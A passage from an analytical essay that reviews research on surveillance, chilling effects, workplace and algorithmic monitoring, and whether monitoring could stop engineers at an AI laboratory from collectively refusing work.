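Technology that makes both monitoring and organising easier does not always make the leader safer overall. If c and k both fall from 4 to 2, the chance that monitoring stops the organisers rises from 6 to 20 percent, but the chance of a successful refusal also rises, from 22 to 32 percent. Both activities had been so difficult that neither side did much, and making organising easier then had a larger effect than making monitoring easier.

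The model favours the leader in two ways. It assumes that more prevention always makes organising less likely, and it treats the opposition as a single group that has already agreed to act together. It cannot account for the anger that Hager and Krakowski found in Poland, or for a refusal that starts by accident.

Nandong's model in *State surveillance and collective dissent* allows for a stronger reaction to surveillance. People expect a better-informed government to repress more, which makes them afraid, but surveillance can also give citizens who share public information an opportunity to coordinate. For example, if a laboratory announced that it would start reading private messages, every engineer would learn of the same grievance at the same time. Whether fear or coordination would have the stronger effect depends on the circumstances, and a model isn't enough to predict it for a real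 company.

### What people stop reading and saying

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 let researchers study how people behave when they learn that a government may be watching. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after the disclosures, by roughly 20 to 30 percent. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker) found that Google searches for terms people thought could get them into trouble with the US government also fell, though only by a few percent.

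Other news could have affected both results, because interest in terrorism changes from month to month. But the two studies used different data and found a change in the same direction, which makes a real effect more likely. Reading an encyclopaedia article is legal and almost never leads to punishment. If people stop doing even that, an engineer might well avoid asking an office assistant about her contract or searching the company's files for an old petition.

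Surveillance may affect speech differently. In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to voice opinions they thought were unpopular, but mainly if they considered the surveillance justified.

If this held in a laboratory, monitoring would silence the engineers who trusted management, while management's strongest critics would keep talking. Those engineers would then be harder to recruit for collective action, because they would hear fewer colleagues like themselves raise doubts. However, the participants only said what they would do about an invented post. They had no career at stake, and nobody asked them to join a protest.

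None of these studies measured collective action. Someone who stops searching for sensitive words may still join a strike, so a chilling effect on a company's own network would not necessarily make a refusal less likely.

### Monitoring at work

Workplace studies are more relevant in one respect, because they involve people who can lose their jobs, but most examine whether monitoring makes people work harder. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totaling about 23,500 people. The average correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, practically zero, and the correlation with stress was 0.11.

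Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples and reached almost the same figures for performance and stress. They also found that monitored people were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more likely to behave in ways that harmed their employer, such as wasting time on purpose (0.09). The two reviews share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

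These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 explains about 1 percent of the variation in stress between people. The results therefore give little support to the idea that monitoring either ruins or disciplines a workforce. Many of the studies used simple laboratory tasks or routine jobs such as call-centre work, where managers can count output. If an engineer became a little less willing to suggest improvements, such a measure would hardly change.

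Monitoring can work well against a specific offence. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Losses from thefts the software could identify fell by about 22 percent, and revenue rose by around 7 percent. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from staff turnover.

This is good evidence for security monitoring but much weaker evidence for loyalty surveillance. The waiters could easily avoid suspicion by no longer stealing and by selling more food. An engineer who doubts her project can't make herself believe in it to satisfy the software, though she can stop writing about her doubts.

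### Being watched by an algorithm

Replacing human watchers with AI could make monitoring cheaper and change how people react to it. Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared human and AI monitoring in four experiments with nearly 1,200 participants. In some experiments, participants had to think of ideas for a theme park while a research assistant or an AI system appeared to monitor them on a video call. The monitor then told them they were not producing enough ideas.

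People who believed AI was watching produced fewer ideas and complained more. In one experiment, more than 30 percent of them criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7 percent of those with a human monitor. They felt the algorithm left them less control over how they worked. In another experiment, this difference disappeared when people imagined AI monitoring meant to help them improve, not to judge them.

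Raveendhran and Fast (2021) take a more favourable view of algorithms, arguing that people may mind tracking less when they think no human is involved, especially if they experience it as useful feedback. The two findings are compatible if the purpose of the monitoring matters more than who does it. Someone may welcome software that privately tells her she has been sitting too long, but resent it if it reports her to a manager. Loyalty surveillance gives an engineer no useful feedback, so an employer could probably make it acceptable only by hiding it or lying about its purpose.

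*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) reports a three-round survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Algorithmic surveillance lowered their trust and their sense of being treated fairly, and it increased their worries about privacy. These reactions influenced whether they complied with the surveillance, changed their behaviour or resisted it. The effects were stronger when workers felt that the system evaluated them without taking account of context.

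Engineers could face the same problem as crowdworkers. But crowdworkers usually work alone, and a platform can replace one within minutes. Their resistance is mostly individual and does the platform little harm. An equally resentful team of scarce engineers could do much more damage, although higher pay and interesting work might also make them more tolerant of surveillance.

### Resignations, organising and refusals

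Researchers who study monitoring often ask people whether they intend to resign, but much less often count how many do. Extra resignations could be expensive for a laboratory. Suppose 10 percent of its 5,000 engineers leave each year, and monitoring raises this to 12 percent. The laboratory would lose another 100 engineers a year. Replacing them would cost $30 million at the earlier assumed price, compared with less than $2 million a year for the monitoring system in the earlier estimate.

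A study could easily miss an effect of that size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it in a year, a researcher would need about 3,800 monitored engineers and 3,800 unmonitored ones. Few technology companies could provide groups that large, and staff in the two groups would soon discuss the monitoring with each other. An average would also not show which engineers were leaving. If the 100 included the people who understood the launch software, their loss could stop the project even though nobody had refused an order.

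Evidence shows that employers try to predict union organising, but not how accurate their predictions are. In 2020 *Business Insider* reported that Whole Foods, a grocery chain owned by Amazon, scored its shops on their risk of unionising. The scores used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from the nearest union office. The company could use such a score to decide where to send managers, without knowing what any one person thought. But the report did not include a test of whether the high-scoring shops were the ones that later organised. Most other accounts of employers spying on unions come from legal cases and journalism, which miss campaigns that ended before anyone noticed them.

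No published study appears to have measured whether monitoring prevents skilled employees from collectively refusing work. Such a study would be extremely hard to do. If 1 in 100 laboratories had a collective refusal in a typical year and monitoring halved that rate, a fair test would need about 4,700 laboratories with monitoring and as many without, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI.

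Researchers could still study smaller questions if a company introduced monitoring in some offices before others. They could compare resignations, reported faults and the number of people willing to sign a petition about pay. The company would have to tell them about the monitoring and let them publish the results. A leader who used the system in secret would learn less from it than he might think, because if no refusal followed, he could not tell whether he had prevented one, and his engineers would have good reason not to tell him.
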